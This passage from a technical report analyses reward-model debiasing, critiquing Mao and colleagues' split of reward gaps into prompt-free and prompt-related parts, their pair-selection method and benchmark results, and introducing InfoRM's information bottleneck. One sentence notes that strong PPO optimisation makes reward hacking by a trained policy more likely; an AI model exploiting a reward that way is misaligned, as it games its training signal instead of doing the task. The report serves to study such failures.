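Suppose s is 1 under half the prompts and 3 under the other half. The gaps are 2 and 6, so d is 4, and the prompt-related gaps are −2 and 2. If the longer response has 500 words instead, the gaps become 4 and 12, d becomes 8, and the prompt-related gaps become −4 and 4. Subtracting d removes the longer response's average advantage, but the part labelled prompt-related still grows with the difference in length. Now suppose s is −1 under half the prompts and 1 under the other half. With 300 and 100 words, the gaps are −2 and 2, and d is 0. By this measure the model has no prompt-free preference for length, even though the longer response's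 score is three times the size of the shorter one's under every prompt.

The two cases differ because s has an average of 2 in one and 0 in the other. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) gives the general rule that the product of two variables is a pure interaction only if the variables are uncorrelated and both have a mean of zero. Otherwise, one variable alone can explain part of the product. A spurious attribute such as length can therefore affect the scores even when d is small, by strengthening or weakening the effect of the prompt.

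### Comparison with analysis of variance

Statisticians split tables of numbers in a similar way, by analysis of variance (ANOVA). Imagine a table of rewards with one row per prompt and one column per response. ANOVA writes each entry as

r(x, y) = μ + a(x) + g(y) + h(x, y).

Here μ is the overall mean, a(x) is the main effect of the prompt, and g(y) is the main effect of the response. The interaction h(x, y) is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. In a reward gap, μ and a(x) cancel, which leaves

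gap = [g(y₁) − g(y₂)] + [h(x, y₁) − h(x, y₂)].

If every prompt has the same weight for all responses, the first bracket is the average gap. ANOVA therefore gives the average that Mao and colleagues rejected, in the version without the offset problem.

A further condition is needed here too. In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) show that one can move amounts between main effects and interactions without changing any prediction. One of their examples, the logical AND, applies well to reward models. Let the reward be 1 if the prompt asks for code and the response contains code, and 0 otherwise. One might call this a pure interaction, because code adds no reward unless the user asked for it. But if half the prompts ask for code and half the responses contain it, the same rewards can also be described another way. A request for code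 in the prompt and code in the response each raise the reward by 0.5 on average, and the interaction adds 0.25 when prompt and response match and subtracts 0.25 when they don't.

Lengerich and colleagues select one description by requiring the interaction to have a weighted mean of zero in every row and column. Their algorithm subtracts the mean of each row and column from the interaction, adds it to the corresponding main effect, and repeats this until all these means are zero. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes the same procedure and adds that the weights can follow the data distribution. The result then changes with the data, as d does. If only 10% of prompts asked for code, the average advantage of responses with code would be 0.1 instead of 0.5. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that such effects are meaningful only with respect to a data distribution.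 On several real datasets, they found that the effects before and after this correction could contradict each other.

The balance condition replaces the requirement of a zero mean with one on probabilities.

| | Average gap, as in ANOVA | Prompt-free gap d |
|---|---|---|
| What must balance over the prompts | Remaining gaps average 0 | Remaining preferences average one half |
| Value for gaps of 10, 0 and 0 | 3.33 | 1.10 |
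| Value for gaps of 20, 0 and 0 | 6.67 | 1.10 |
| Adds up across pairs | Yes, if all pairs use the same prompt weights | Not in general |
| Depends on the mix of prompts | Yes | Yes |

The average gap gives each response a score of its own, but a few extreme values can determine the average. The prompt-free gap d resists extreme values and follows the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry model assigns, but it gives no such score, because the gaps from y₁ to y₂ and from y₂ to y₃ need not add up to the gap from y₁ to y₃. Capping large gaps before averaging would not combine the advantages, because capped gaps need not add up either. Even the average gaps need not add up when they are weighted by P(x | y₁, y₂), because these weights differ from pair to pair.

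Both methods need rewards for the same responses under several prompts. In a preference dataset, each response usually appears with only one prompt, so the main effect cannot be separated from the interaction. A trained reward model can supply the missing rewards because it can score any combination of prompt and response.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski collected scores for responses under original, swapped and generic prompts, which fill in part of such a table. They estimated that whether a response was paired with its own prompt affected the score most, 4 to 18 times as much as the choice of response did. Among wrong prompts, the choice of prompt affected the score about as much as the choice of response did.

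These figures describe individual scores, however, and most of the effect of a match may cancel when one score in a preference pair is subtracted from the other, just as a shared penalty for a random prompt does. The interaction in a table of scores can therefore be very large while the prompt-related gaps within preference pairs remain small.

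## What the mutual-information argument establishes

Under the balance condition, one subtracts from the reward gap the number that leaves neither response ahead on average. Stating this requires no information theory, but Mao and colleagues derive it from an optimisation problem about mutual information and describe the two resulting rewards as independent components. If the derivation singles out this split, anyone who accepts its premises must accept the split. Otherwise, the balance condition is one convention among several and needs another defence.

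### Four random labels

Mutual information relates random variables, so the argument first turns reward gaps into random preference labels. For a prompt and two responses drawn from the data distribution, a label is 1 (y₁ wins) with probability σ(gap) and 0 (y₂ wins) otherwise. Mao and colleagues define four such labels, each with its own random draw. The table gives the probability of a 1 for the earlier response pair, which has gaps of 10, 0 and 0 under three equally likely prompts and a prompt-free gap of 1.10.

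| Label | What sets the coin's chance | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | Full reward gap | almost 100% | 50% | 50% |
| W̃ | Average of W's chances over the prompts | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Z | Prompt-related gap | almost 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Z̃ | Prompt-free gap | 75% | 75% | 75% |

W̃ and Z̃ are different labels, although neither depends on the prompt. W̃ comes directly from the trained reward model, whereas Z and Z̃ depend on how one splits the gap.

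### The optimisation problem

The split should solve the following problem, in which the prompt-related and prompt-free gaps must add up to the full gap:

maximise H(Z), subject to I(Z; W̃) = 0 and I(Z̃; W̃) = I(Z̃; W).

The constraint I(Z; W̃) = 0 is meant to keep prompt-free preference out of the prompt-related reward, and the equality I(Z̃; W̃) = I(Z̃; W) is meant to keep prompt-related preference out of the prompt-free reward. W reflects the prompt and W̃ does not, so if Z̃ shared more information with W than with W̃, the extra information would have to come from the prompt.

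These constraints alone allow a useless solution. If the prompt-related gap is +∞ and the prompt-free gap is −∞ for every prompt and pair, then Z is always 1 and Z̃ is always 0. A constant shares no information with anything, so all three mutual informations are zero and both constraints hold. Mao and colleagues add the entropy term to exclude this case, since a constant has zero entropy, while a label that is 1 half the time has the maximum of 1 bit.

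They also say that maximising H(Z) ensures sufficient information in Z. This is doubtful, because entropy measures how unpredictable a label is, whatever the reason. If the prompt-related gap were 0 under every prompt, Z would be a fair coin flip, with one bit of entropy but no information about the prompt. I(Z; X | Y), where Y is again the two responses, measures the prompt's contribution, but it does not appear in the optimisation problem.

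### The two theorems

Theorem 1 states that if the prompt-free reward depends only on the response, then I(Z̃; W̃) = I(Z̃; W). The published proof expands every entropy, but there is a shorter argument. For a fixed pair of responses, Z̃ has the same probability of being 1 under every prompt, so the probability that Z̃ and W are both 1 is P(Z̃ = 1) times the average over prompts of the probability that W = 1. That average is P(W̃ = 1) by definition. Z̃ therefore has the same joint distribution with W as with W̃, and so the same mutual information.

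Mao and colleagues had already defined the prompt-free reward as depending only on the response, so the equality excludes nothing further. The equality also could not replace the definition, because it would still hold even if the supposedly prompt-free gap changed with some detail of the prompt that has no bearing on the full gap, such as whether the prompt ends in a full stop.

Theorem 2 states that any bounded reward has a split that satisfies the balance condition for every pair of responses, and that this split solves the problem. As explained above, each pair has exactly one suitable d. With that d, Z has a 50% chance of being 1 for every pair, whatever the chance that W̃ is 1. The chance that both are 1 is then half the chance that W̃ is 1, which makes the two labels independent. Z is also 1 half the time overall, so its entropy is 1 bit and no other split can do better.

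The theorem is stated for reward functions, but its proof constructs a separate gap for each pair. When the same responses occur in several pairs, these gaps need not add up consistently, so there may be no prompt-free reward function that produces them. More importantly, the proof shows only that the balanced split is an optimum, whereas Mao and colleagues call it "the optimal solution". The rest of this section presents this report's own checks for other optima.

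### One equation for the whole dataset

Two binary labels are independent exactly when their covariance is zero. Once one knows how often each label is 1, the only number still free is how often both are 1 together. For a given pair of responses, let q be W̃'s chance of being 1 and s be Z's chance averaged over the prompts. Then I(Z; W̃) = 0 means

average of (s × q) = (average of s) × (average of q),

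with all averages taken over the pairs in the dataset. This is a single equation. Maximal entropy adds at most one more, that the average of s is one half. A dataset of 100,000 pairs has 100,000 prompt-free gaps to determine, and two equations cannot do it.

Two pairs are enough to show the problem. Suppose they are equally common, and the reward model scores y₁ 1.39 higher than y₂ in both, under every prompt.

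| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Full gap under every prompt | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Balanced split: prompt-free gap | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Balanced split: prompt-related gap | 0 | 0 |
| Alternative split: prompt-free gap | −0.81 | 3.58 |
| Alternative split: prompt-related gap | 2.20 | −2.20 |

The prompt has no effect on either gap, so the balanced split is clearly the right one. Yet the alternative also solves the problem. Its Z has a 90% chance of being 1 in pair A and a 10% chance in pair B, which averages to one half and gives 1 bit of entropy. W̃ has an 80% chance of being 1 in both pairs, so its value gives no information about which pair was drawn, and therefore none about Z. The equality follows from Theorem 1 because the prompt-free gaps do not depend on the prompt.

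Mao and colleagues describe I(Z; W̃) = 0 as removing all information in Z that relates to prompt-free preference. In this example, the constraint removes none of that information. Someone who sees the two responses knows which pair it is and can predict Z with 90% accuracy, so the responses carry 0.53 bits of information about Z. The constraint applies only to W̃, a single coin toss that reveals very little about the responses.

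### What random order does to the entropy term

The meaning of a label of 1 depends on which response comes first. Mao and colleagues weight prompts by P(x) · P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x), which stays the same when the responses are swapped, and they stress that the weights should not depend on which response is better. The natural reading is that each pair is equally likely to come in either order.

Reversing the order of a pair changes the sign of any reward difference, and σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). If Z has a 90% chance of being 1 in one order, it has a 10% chance in the other, and the average is 50%. The same holds for every pair and every finite prompt-related reward function, so H(Z) is always 1 bit and maximising it does not rule out any of these functions.

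The infinite solution doesn't need to be excluded either. It would have to score y₁ infinitely higher than y₂, and y₂ infinitely higher than y₁ when their order is swapped. No reward function can do both, because swapping the responses flips the sign of r₁(x, y₁) − r₁(x, y₂). The alternative split in the table doesn't have this problem, and it also passes every test when the order is random.

If the dataset always listed the chosen response first, the entropy term would affect training, but it would penalise the wrong thing. A prompt-related reward that scored every chosen response far above the rejected one would make Z nearly constant, and the entropy term would penalise that. Maximal entropy would require the prompt-related reward to give the chosen responses an average preference of only 50%, no better than chance, whereas the stated aim of training is a large prompt-related gap in their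 favour.

### A condition that does fix the gap

A small change repairs the argument. Instead of asking that Z be independent of W̃, ask that it be independent of the responses themselves:

I(Z; Y₁, Y₂) = 0.

Requiring I(Z; Y₁, Y₂) to be zero is stronger than requiring I(Z; W̃) to be zero. Z and W̃ are connected only through the responses, so by the data processing inequality I(Z; W̃) is at most I(Z; Y₁, Y₂). The alternative split fails the stronger requirement by 0.53 bits.

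Independence from the responses means that s, the average chance of a 1, is the same number for every pair in every order. Reversing the order turns s into 1 − s, so that number can only be one half. This is exactly the balance condition. Conversely, if s is one half for every pair, the responses say nothing about Z. And since only one d per pair satisfies the balance condition, the demand leaves a single split, provided that the prompt-free gap may not depend on the prompt. (With a fixed order, s could be 0.7 throughout and the entropy term would be needed to bring it to one half.)

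By the chain rule, the total information about Z is I(Z; Y) + I(Z; X | Y), and the balance condition sets I(Z; Y) to zero. Learning anything about Z therefore requires the prompt, and in this sense the name "prompt-related" is justified. The flaw in the published argument does not change the method's numbers, because the algorithm computes d from the balance condition and never solves the optimisation problem directly.

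### Independent labels, dependent gaps

Even the stronger condition concerns only Z, a random binary label whose probability is set by the prompt-related gap. The gap itself can still depend on the responses. The reward that multiplies length by a prompt-dependent score is again an example. Its prompt-related gaps were −2 and 2 when the responses differed by 200 words, and −4 and 4 when they differed by 400. Z averages one half in both cases, so it is independent of the difference in length. But the size of the gap reveals which case it is, and so carries a full bit about the difference in length if the two cases are equally common. Once the prompt has determined which response the reward favours, the preference for that response is 88% when the lengths differ by 200 words and 98% when they differ by 400.

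Research on fairness makes a similar distinction. A classifier may compute a score for each person and answer yes when the score exceeds a threshold. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) points out that demographic parity, where groups get a yes at equal rates, can hold at one threshold and fail at another. The paper's stronger criterion requires the score to be independent of the sensitive attribute, so that parity holds at every threshold. The balance condition resembles parity at a single threshold, since it equalises an average preference but does not fix the distribution of gaps.

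Subtracting d could not meet the stronger criterion in general, because it shifts all the gaps for a pair by the same amount and leaves their spread across prompts unchanged. Full independence would also be a poor goal, because the spread should depend on the responses. A formal legal definition should get a much higher reward than a casual explanation for some askers and a much lower one for others, whereas two nearly identical answers should differ little in reward under any prompt. The spread becomes a problem when it follows a spurious attribute such as length.

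The prompt-related gap can even be correlated with the prompt-free gap. Comparing d with the average gap used in analysis of variance shows this for the pair with gaps of 10, 0 and 0.

| | Subtract the average gap, 3.33 | Subtract d, 1.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining gaps | 6.67, −3.33, −3.33 | 8.90, −1.10, −1.10 |
| Average remaining gap | 0 | 2.23 |
| Average remaining preference for y₁ | 36% | 50% |

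Subtracting the average gap leaves a remainder with a mean of zero for every pair, so it is uncorrelated with anything computed from the responses. But the responses still help to predict the label, which favours y₂ here. Subtracting d instead makes the label unpredictable from the responses, but the remaining gaps still favour y₁ on average, as d does. For a developer who wants to use the prompt-related reward as a score, removing the correlation matters more, because best-of-N comparisons and policy updates use the numerical scores rather than randomly drawn labels.

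### What the information theory leaves to choice

The split does not divide the reward model's information so that the prompt-free reward holds the bits that come from the responses and the prompt-related reward holds those the prompt adds. For the same pair in random order, the information is as follows.

| Label | Bits from the responses alone | Bits the prompt adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, from the full gap | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
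| Z̃, from the prompt-free gap | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Z, from the prompt-related gap | 0 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The quantities that should be zero are zero, but the parts together contain 0.65 bits, almost twice as much as the full reward. Under prompts B and C, the full reward has no preference. Subtracting 1.10 from its gap gives the prompt-related reward a 75% preference for y₂ under both prompts, and this preference counts as information about Z. The split defines the reward gaps so that they add up, but that doesn't make the information add up too.

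The information-theoretic criterion is that the responses alone should not predict the prompt-related label. This determines d only after several other decisions, none of which follows from mutual information. The two parts must add up to the gap, the prompt-free part must be one number per pair, and someone must decide which prompts count and how much weight each gets. Applying the criterion to preferences rather than rewards is also a choice that has consequences.

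Work on a related problem shows how much that last choice can matter. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, meaning information that affects people's feedback but is missing from the training data. They prove that standard preference learning combines judgements across hidden contexts by a voting rule called Borda count, and that this can give very different results from averaging utilities. The prompt would be hidden context for a reward model trained on responses alone. Such a model would average preferences, as d does, because it would rank each response by its average chance of beating the others. But it would also give each response its own score, so it could never produce a cycle, as d can. In the earlier example, where y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁, Borda count gives a three-way tie.

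## Training with the split and what it achieved

Mao and colleagues use the prompt-free gap d to choose which preference pairs the reward model learns from at each step. They never subtract d from a score, and the finished model gives each response a single reward, as usual. Any benefit of the split must therefore come from the choice of training pairs.

### Computing the prompt-free gap

For each pair of responses in a batch, the algorithm takes the pair's own prompt and K − 1 others from the dataset. The current reward model scores both responses under each of these K prompts, which gives K reward gaps. The algorithm then uses binary search to find the value d at which the weighted average of σ(gap − d) is one half. This works because the average falls as d rises. At each step, the search tests the midpoint of a range and keeps the upper half if the average is above one half and the lower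 half if not.

Suppose the gap is 4 under the pair's own prompt and 0 under four others, all with equal weight. The search starts at d = 0, the middle of the range from −4 to 4. The average there is 0.60, so d has to be higher. The average is 0.27 at d = 2 and 0.41 at d = 1, so both values of d are too high. A d of 0.5 is only slightly too high, and the search settles on 0.48. Twenty steps narrow the range to less than 0.00001.

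The search takes almost no compute, because the K gaps stay the same while d changes. Scoring takes more. With K = 5, each pair needs ten scores instead of two, although the eight extra scores require no gradients. But the method doesn't need a second reward model trained on responses alone.

### How much the true prompt counts

In principle, Mao and colleagues draw prompts from the dataset and weight each by P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x), the probability that the prompt would lead to both responses. These probabilities don't depend on the reward model, so a developer can compute them once before training.

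For responses of ordinary length, however, such weights are extremely uneven. If each token (a word or part of a word) is only 5% more likely under the true prompt than under a random one, two responses of 100 tokens each would give the true prompt 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, times the weight of a random prompt. Even alongside 100 random prompts, it would have 99.4% of the total weight.

Mao and colleagues also offer a shortcut that avoids computing the probabilities. The true prompt gets a fixed weight p, and each of the others gets (1 − p)/(K − 1). The equation for d becomes

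p · σ(true gap − d) + (1 − p) · (average of σ(gap − d) over the other prompts) = 1/2.

The choice of p can reverse the algorithm's decisions. The table compares two pairs. In pair A, the gap is 4 under the true prompt and 0 under four others, so the reward model's preference depends entirely on the prompt. In pair B, the gap is 2 under all five prompts, so the preference doesn't depend on the prompt at all.

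| p | d for pair A | Prompt-related gap for pair A | d for pair B | Pair with the smaller d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 3.52 | 2 | A |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 | Neither |
| 0.9 | 3.79 | 0.21 | 2 | B |
| 1 | 4.00 | 0 | 2 | B |

With p = 0.2, the algorithm prioritises pair A for training and treats pair B as the prejudiced one, as intended. With p = 0.9, it does the opposite. At p = 1, the other prompts have no influence and d is the whole reward gap, so the method trains on the pairs that are hardest for the reward model.

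Once p exceeds one half, the true prompt largely determines d, whatever the reward model does under the other prompts. Together, the other prompts contribute somewhere between 0 and 1 − p to the average. For the total to be one half, σ(true gap − d) must therefore lie between (2p − 1)/(2p) and 1/(2p). This limits the prompt-related gap to

ln(1 / (2p − 1))

in either direction. The limit is 1.61 for p = 0.6, 0.69 for p = 0.75 and 0.22 for p = 0.9. Even a reward model that followed every prompt perfectly could not show a prompt-related gap above 0.22 if p were 0.9.

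The exact weights would usually put p close to 1, as the token calculation suggests, so a shortcut with a much smaller p doesn't approximate them. It instead measures how much of the gap remains when the prompt is replaced with an arbitrary one. That may be more useful to measure, but there is no clear right answer when both responses are off topic.

Mao and colleagues give no value for p or K. They describe prompt-related gaps that grow steadily during training. A p near 1 would almost entirely prevent that growth, so they probably used a smaller value. The paper appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, and in the conference's required checklist they said they would release the code in the future. Without the code, anyone reimplementing the method from the paper has to guess the parameter that decides which pairs count as prejudiced.

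### Choosing the pairs

At each step, the algorithm sorts the d values of a batch into two clusters, small and large. If the values are −1, −0.5, 0, 3 and 3.5, the clusters have means of −0.5 and 3.25, and the boundary halfway between them is about 1.4. Because batches differ and the reward model keeps changing, the algorithm uses a moving average of the boundaries from recent batches as its threshold. With a weight of 0.9 on the old threshold, a new boundary of 1.4 would move a threshold of 1.0 only to 1.04.

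The reward model then trains with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on the pairs below the threshold. Mao and colleagues return the pairs above it to the pool, because a pair that is unhelpful now may become useful as the model changes. Returned pairs have some probability of being used the next time they come up. Each pair can return only a limited number of times, so that training doesn't cycle endlessly through pairs with a large d.

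They argue that updates are more useful when d is small. An update on a preference pair raises the total gap, and this increase may come from the prompt-free part, d, the prompt-related part, or both. If d is negative, the reward model tends to favour the rejected response whatever the prompt. Raising d weakens that bias, and raising the prompt-related gap teaches the model something about the prompt. If d is already large and positive, raising it further strengthens a bias towards the chosen response regardless of the prompt. If the prompt-related gap is also large, the total gap is so large that the pair has almost no effect on the weights.

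"Small" here means low on the number line, so −5 counts as smaller than 0. The stated goal, however, is a d close to zero. The algorithm raises negative values directly but lowers positive values only as a side effect of training on other pairs.

For example, suppose a reward model looks only at length and scores the longer response g points higher. Then d = g for pairs in which the longer response won, and d = −g for pairs in which the shorter one won. While g is positive, the algorithm trains mostly on pairs the shorter response won, which lowers g. If g drops below zero, it trains mostly on pairs the longer response won, which raises g again. This keeps g near zero, whereas ordinary training on data in which the longer response wins 80% of the time would bring it to 1.39.

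This correction depends on counterexamples. If the longer response won in every pair, all pairs would have the same d, and the selection could not reduce the preference for length. The correction also does not distinguish harmful prejudices from sound preferences. Suppose an annotator mistakenly marks a garbled response as chosen over a clear one. A good reward model favours the clear response under almost any prompt, so this pair has a very negative d and the algorithm repeatedly selects it for training. Any method that concentrates on examples the model gets wrong has the same problem with mislabelled pairs.

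### Selecting by the total gap instead

Mao and colleagues mention a simpler rule, training more on pairs with a small or negative total gap, which would require no extra prompts, no weights and no search. They note that similar methods exist for training language models, but their experiments don't include this rule as a comparison.

If a reward model ignores the prompt, the extreme case that motivates the split, its gap is the same under every prompt, so d equals the total gap and both rules select the same pairs. The rules can differ only to the extent that the model already uses the prompt. The table gives four examples, with a threshold of 1.5 for both rules. The fifth column is 1 − σ(total gap), the factor that scales a pair's effect on the weights.

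| The reward model favours | d | Prompt-related gap | Total gap | Effect on weights | Small-d rule | Small-total rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rejected response in general | −2 | 1 | −1 | 0.73 | Train | Train |
| The chosen response because of the prompt | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.05 | Train | Skip |
| The chosen response in general | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.05 | Skip | Skip |
| The chosen response in general, but not for this prompt | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0.50 | Skip | Train |

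The rules disagree on the second and fourth rows. The disagreement over the second hardly matters, because training on that pair barely changes the weights. The fourth is more important. There the reward model usually scores the chosen response higher, but the actual prompt cancels that preference, so the model probably interprets the prompt wrongly. The small-d rule skips the pair because training on it might strengthen the general preference further. But the pair could equally be among the most useful in the data for teaching the model about the prompt. The published argument for small d doesn't cover a strongly negative prompt-related gap, and only an experiment could establish which rule is better.

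A comparison would also show whether the gains reported below come from separating the prompt-free part or from concentrating on hard examples.

### Two datasets with a planted flaw

Mao and colleagues first tested the method on two modified versions of SHP. They trained a reward model on each version, starting from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model. They repeated the training with three random seeds and measured accuracy on RewardBench, where guessing would score 50%.

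The length-biased version keeps every pair in which the chosen response is longer and adds a quarter as many in which it is shorter, for an 80/20 mix. During ordinary training, d rose quickly for pairs with a longer chosen response and fell for the others, so d tracked the length preference as it formed. With selection, the pairs stayed close to d = 0 while their prompt-related gaps grew.

The adversarial version is the dataset of reversals described earlier, which includes label-swapped copies with an added request for a long or short response. "Clean data" in the table means the same dataset without these copies.

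| Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-biased, ordinary | 78.0 | 29.8 | 36.4 | 58.2 | 50.6 ± 1.0 |
| Length-biased, small d | 86.8 | 31.1 | 45.1 | 60.3 | 55.8 ± 1.1 |
| Adversarial, ordinary | 80.7 | 28.5 | 40.2 | 36.5 | 46.4 ± 1.3 |
| Adversarial, small d | 84.3 | 30.9 | 43.2 | 46.7 | 51.6 ± 0.8 |
| Clean data, ordinary | 84.9 | 31.3 | 42.8 | 49.0 | 52.0 ± 0.9 |

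The figures after ± are standard deviations across the seeds. Both improvements in the average are large compared with this variation. (The four categories for small d on the adversarial set average 51.3, slightly less than the printed 51.6.)

The improvement on the length-biased set is uneven. Accuracy rises by about 9 points in Chat and Safety, but by only 2.1 in Reasoning and 1.3 in Chat Hard. Chat Hard is the most informative category here because RewardBench's creators built much of it from pairs in which the rejected response is a polished answer to a slightly different request, so ranking them correctly depends on the details of the prompt. All five models score around 30% there, well below chance, so they systematically score the polished but wrong answer higher, and selection by d barely changes this.

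The increase in Safety has a simpler possible explanation. Many safety pairs compare a refusal with an answer to a harmful request, and refusals tend to be short. A reward model that favours long responses will get many of these pairs wrong, and weakening that preference will improve its accuracy even if it uses the prompt no more than before. The experiment therefore supports the claim that selection reduces a length preference much more strongly than it supports the claim that the reward model learns more about prompts.

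On the adversarial set, selection recovers nearly all of the accuracy lost to the added pairs, but it does no better than leaving them out. The added pairs contain some information, since their labels are correct given the extra sentence, and a method that extracted it might have done better than training on the clean data alone. Selection probably mostly filtered the added pairs out. The prompt-free preference for the originally rejected responses gives the added pairs a large d and the original pairs a small one, so the algorithm would train on the original pairs. Selection by total gap might have worked here too, because only two sentences distinguish the added pairs, and once a model has learned to recognise these sentences, the added pairs become easy and their total gaps become large.

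Mao and colleagues also checked whether d still detects a length preference when the reward is a product instead of a sum. They constructed an artificial reward by multiplying a response's length, relative to the dataset average, by a quality score, with some random noise. The score is 1.0 for the better response under a given prompt, 0.1 for the worse one and 0.5 for each if they are equally good. For example, suppose the chosen response is half the average length and the rejected one is one and a half times the average. The reward gap is 0.35 under a prompt where the chosen response is better, −0.5 where the two are equal and −1.45 where the rejected response is better. If these three kinds of prompt are equally common, the mean gap is −0.53 and d is also negative. With the lengths reversed, d is positive. Under the small-d rule, training would therefore use the pair with the short chosen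 response first, as it should. In a plot of the SHP pairs, most of those with a shorter chosen response had a smaller d. Mao and colleagues checked only the measurement and did not train a reward model on the result.

### Larger reward models and more data

In their main experiments, Mao and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, both on the unmodified SHP dataset and on a larger set of 300,000 preference pairs. They compared their method with ordinary training and with RRM, which adds artificial pairs of mismatched prompts and responses to the training data. The table shows RewardBench percentages, averaged over three seeds.

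| Data and base model | Average: ordinary | Average: RRM | Average: small d | Chat Hard: ordinary | Chat Hard: RRM | Chat Hard: small d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, Llama 8B | 63 | 67 | 72 | 39 | 45 | 46 |
| SHP, Mistral 7B | 55 | 58 | 64 | 33 | 37 | 39 |
| 300,000 pairs, Llama 8B | 72 | 77 | 82 | 50 | 56 | 59 |
| 300,000 pairs, Mistral 7B | 66 | 70 | 75 | 49 | 52 | 56 |

Selection by d raises the average by 9 or 10 points over ordinary training in all four settings and by 5 or 6 over RRM. The averages vary by 1 to 4 points between seeds, most for ordinary training of Mistral on SHP. These results are good evidence that the method helps on RewardBench and that the benefit doesn't disappear with better data. Replacing SHP with the larger dataset improves ordinary training by 9 points for Llama and 11 for Mistral, so selection by d helps about as much as that change of dataset.

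Chat Hard scores rise 6 to 9 points over ordinary training here, a larger gain than in the 1B experiments. Still, every model trained on SHP stays below 50% in Chat Hard, and the best result with the larger dataset is 59%. The advantage over RRM in Chat Hard is only 1 to 4 points, although the prompt should matter most there. It is 7 to 16 points in Reasoning, 4 to 7 in Safety, and 0 to 2 in Chat, where RRM already scores 89% or more.

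Mao and colleagues attribute their method's advantage over RRM to the labels. RRM trains on mismatched combinations that no annotator judged, which could disturb what the model learns from real preferences. Their method uses mismatched prompts only to measure d and trains only on human labels. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

They also chose the clustering method and the weight of the moving average based on the results, which could exaggerate the benefit. This effect appears small, since the four combinations they tried with Llama on SHP averaged 70% to 72% on RewardBench, and even the worst beat RRM's 67%. They report no such comparison for p or K, although the earlier calculation suggests that p could matter far more than either setting they varied.

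### Policies trained or selected with the rewards

The remaining experiments test whether better rewards lead to better responses. Mao and colleagues used the reward models trained on SHP to choose pairs for DPO and to select the best of 4 or 32 responses. They evaluated the results on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares responses with those of a reference model. The benchmark reports a raw win rate and one adjusted for the judge's tendency to favour longer responses.

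| Use of the reward | Win rate | Ordinary | RRM | Small d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Length-adjusted | 30.5 ± 1.6 | 39.5 ± 0.6 | 40.6 ± 1.2 |
| DPO | Raw | 38.8 ± 1.3 | 40.9 ± 0.8 | 42.3 ± 0.9 |
| Best of 4 | Length-adjusted | 33.2 ± 2.1 | 35.3 ± 1.4 | 38.5 ± 1.0 |
| Best of 4 | Raw | 42.5 ± 1.7 | 38.4 ± 1.5 | 45.0 ± 1.1 |
| Best of 32 | Length-adjusted | 35.8 ± 1.8 | 41.1 ± 1.9 | 44.7 ± 1.7 |
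| Best of 32 | Raw | 45.1 ± 2.0 | 44.9 ± 1.2 | 48.3 ± 0.9 |

The small-d reward gives the best result in every row. With DPO, it gains 10.1 points over the ordinary reward in the length-adjusted rate but only 3.5 in the raw rate. This suggests that the ordinary reward favours longer responses, which win partly because of their length, and that much of the improvement comes from removing this advantage. RRM's length-adjusted rate with DPO is only 1.1 points below that of the small-d reward, a difference too small to distinguish reliably from chance with three seeds. When used to select from 32 responses, the small-d reward leads RRM by more than 3 points on both measures.

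MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of 10, gives a similar result for the DPO policies. In the first turn, the small-d policy scores 8.44, close to RRM's 8.35 and above the 7.83 of ordinary training. In the second, it scores 8.03, compared with 7.46 for RRM and 6.51 for ordinary training. The second turn is a follow-up request that makes sense only given the first, so a larger gain there would be expected if the reward depended more on context. However, the policy may also have improved for other reasons, which can't be ruled out from these scores.

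Mao and colleagues don't report how the policy performed before DPO or selection, so their results rank the three rewards but don't show how much any of them improved the policy.

The published experiments don't include PPO or otherwise test the reward under strong optimisation. Moving from 4 to 32 candidates raises the length-adjusted rate by 6.2 points with the small-d reward and by 2.6 with the ordinary one, so more selection still helps. But picking the best of 32 is mild optimisation, equivalent to a KL divergence of at most ln 32 − 31/32, or about 2.5. PPO can move a policy much further from its starting point and lead it to produce responses unlike any in the preference data, where reward hacking is more likely.

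## Compressing the representation with an information bottleneck

Unlike choosing training pairs by d, InfoRM changes the reward model itself. It limits how much information the model's internal vector can hold about the prompt and response by adding a penalty on that information to the ordinary preference loss. This encourages the model to drop details that don't help predict preferences. Its developers also tested it with PPO.

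### From relevant information to a trainable loss

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) defines the relevant information in a signal as the information it provides about a second signal. A recording of speech holds far more information than a transcript of the words, and how much of the extra information one can discard depends on the task. The sound of the voice hardly matters for transcription, but it is essential for identifying the speaker.

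In a reward model, the signal is the text T of a prompt and its responses, and the second signal is the preference label L. The bottleneck looks for a representation S that maximises

I(S; L) − β · I(T; S).

There is no reason to discard any information when β is zero, but the best representation becomes a constant when β is very large. "Relevant" here means only that the information helps predict which response the annotators chose.

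Tishby and colleagues found exact equations for the solution, but using them requires the joint distribution of T and L, which nobody has for long texts. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaced both information terms with bounds that a neural network can optimise by ordinary training. The method reduced the error rate on images of handwritten digits from 1.38% to 1.13% at β = 0.001. When β was above about 0.01, the error rose sharply because the representation held less than the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart.

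### A random vector between the text and the score

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, applied this method to reward models. Instead of turning the final hidden state directly into a score, InfoRM first computes from it a mean m and a variance v for each coordinate of a shorter vector, typically with 128 coordinates. It then draws each coordinate as

s = m + √v · ε,

where ε is fresh noise from a standard normal distribution. A small neural network reads the reward from this latent vector.

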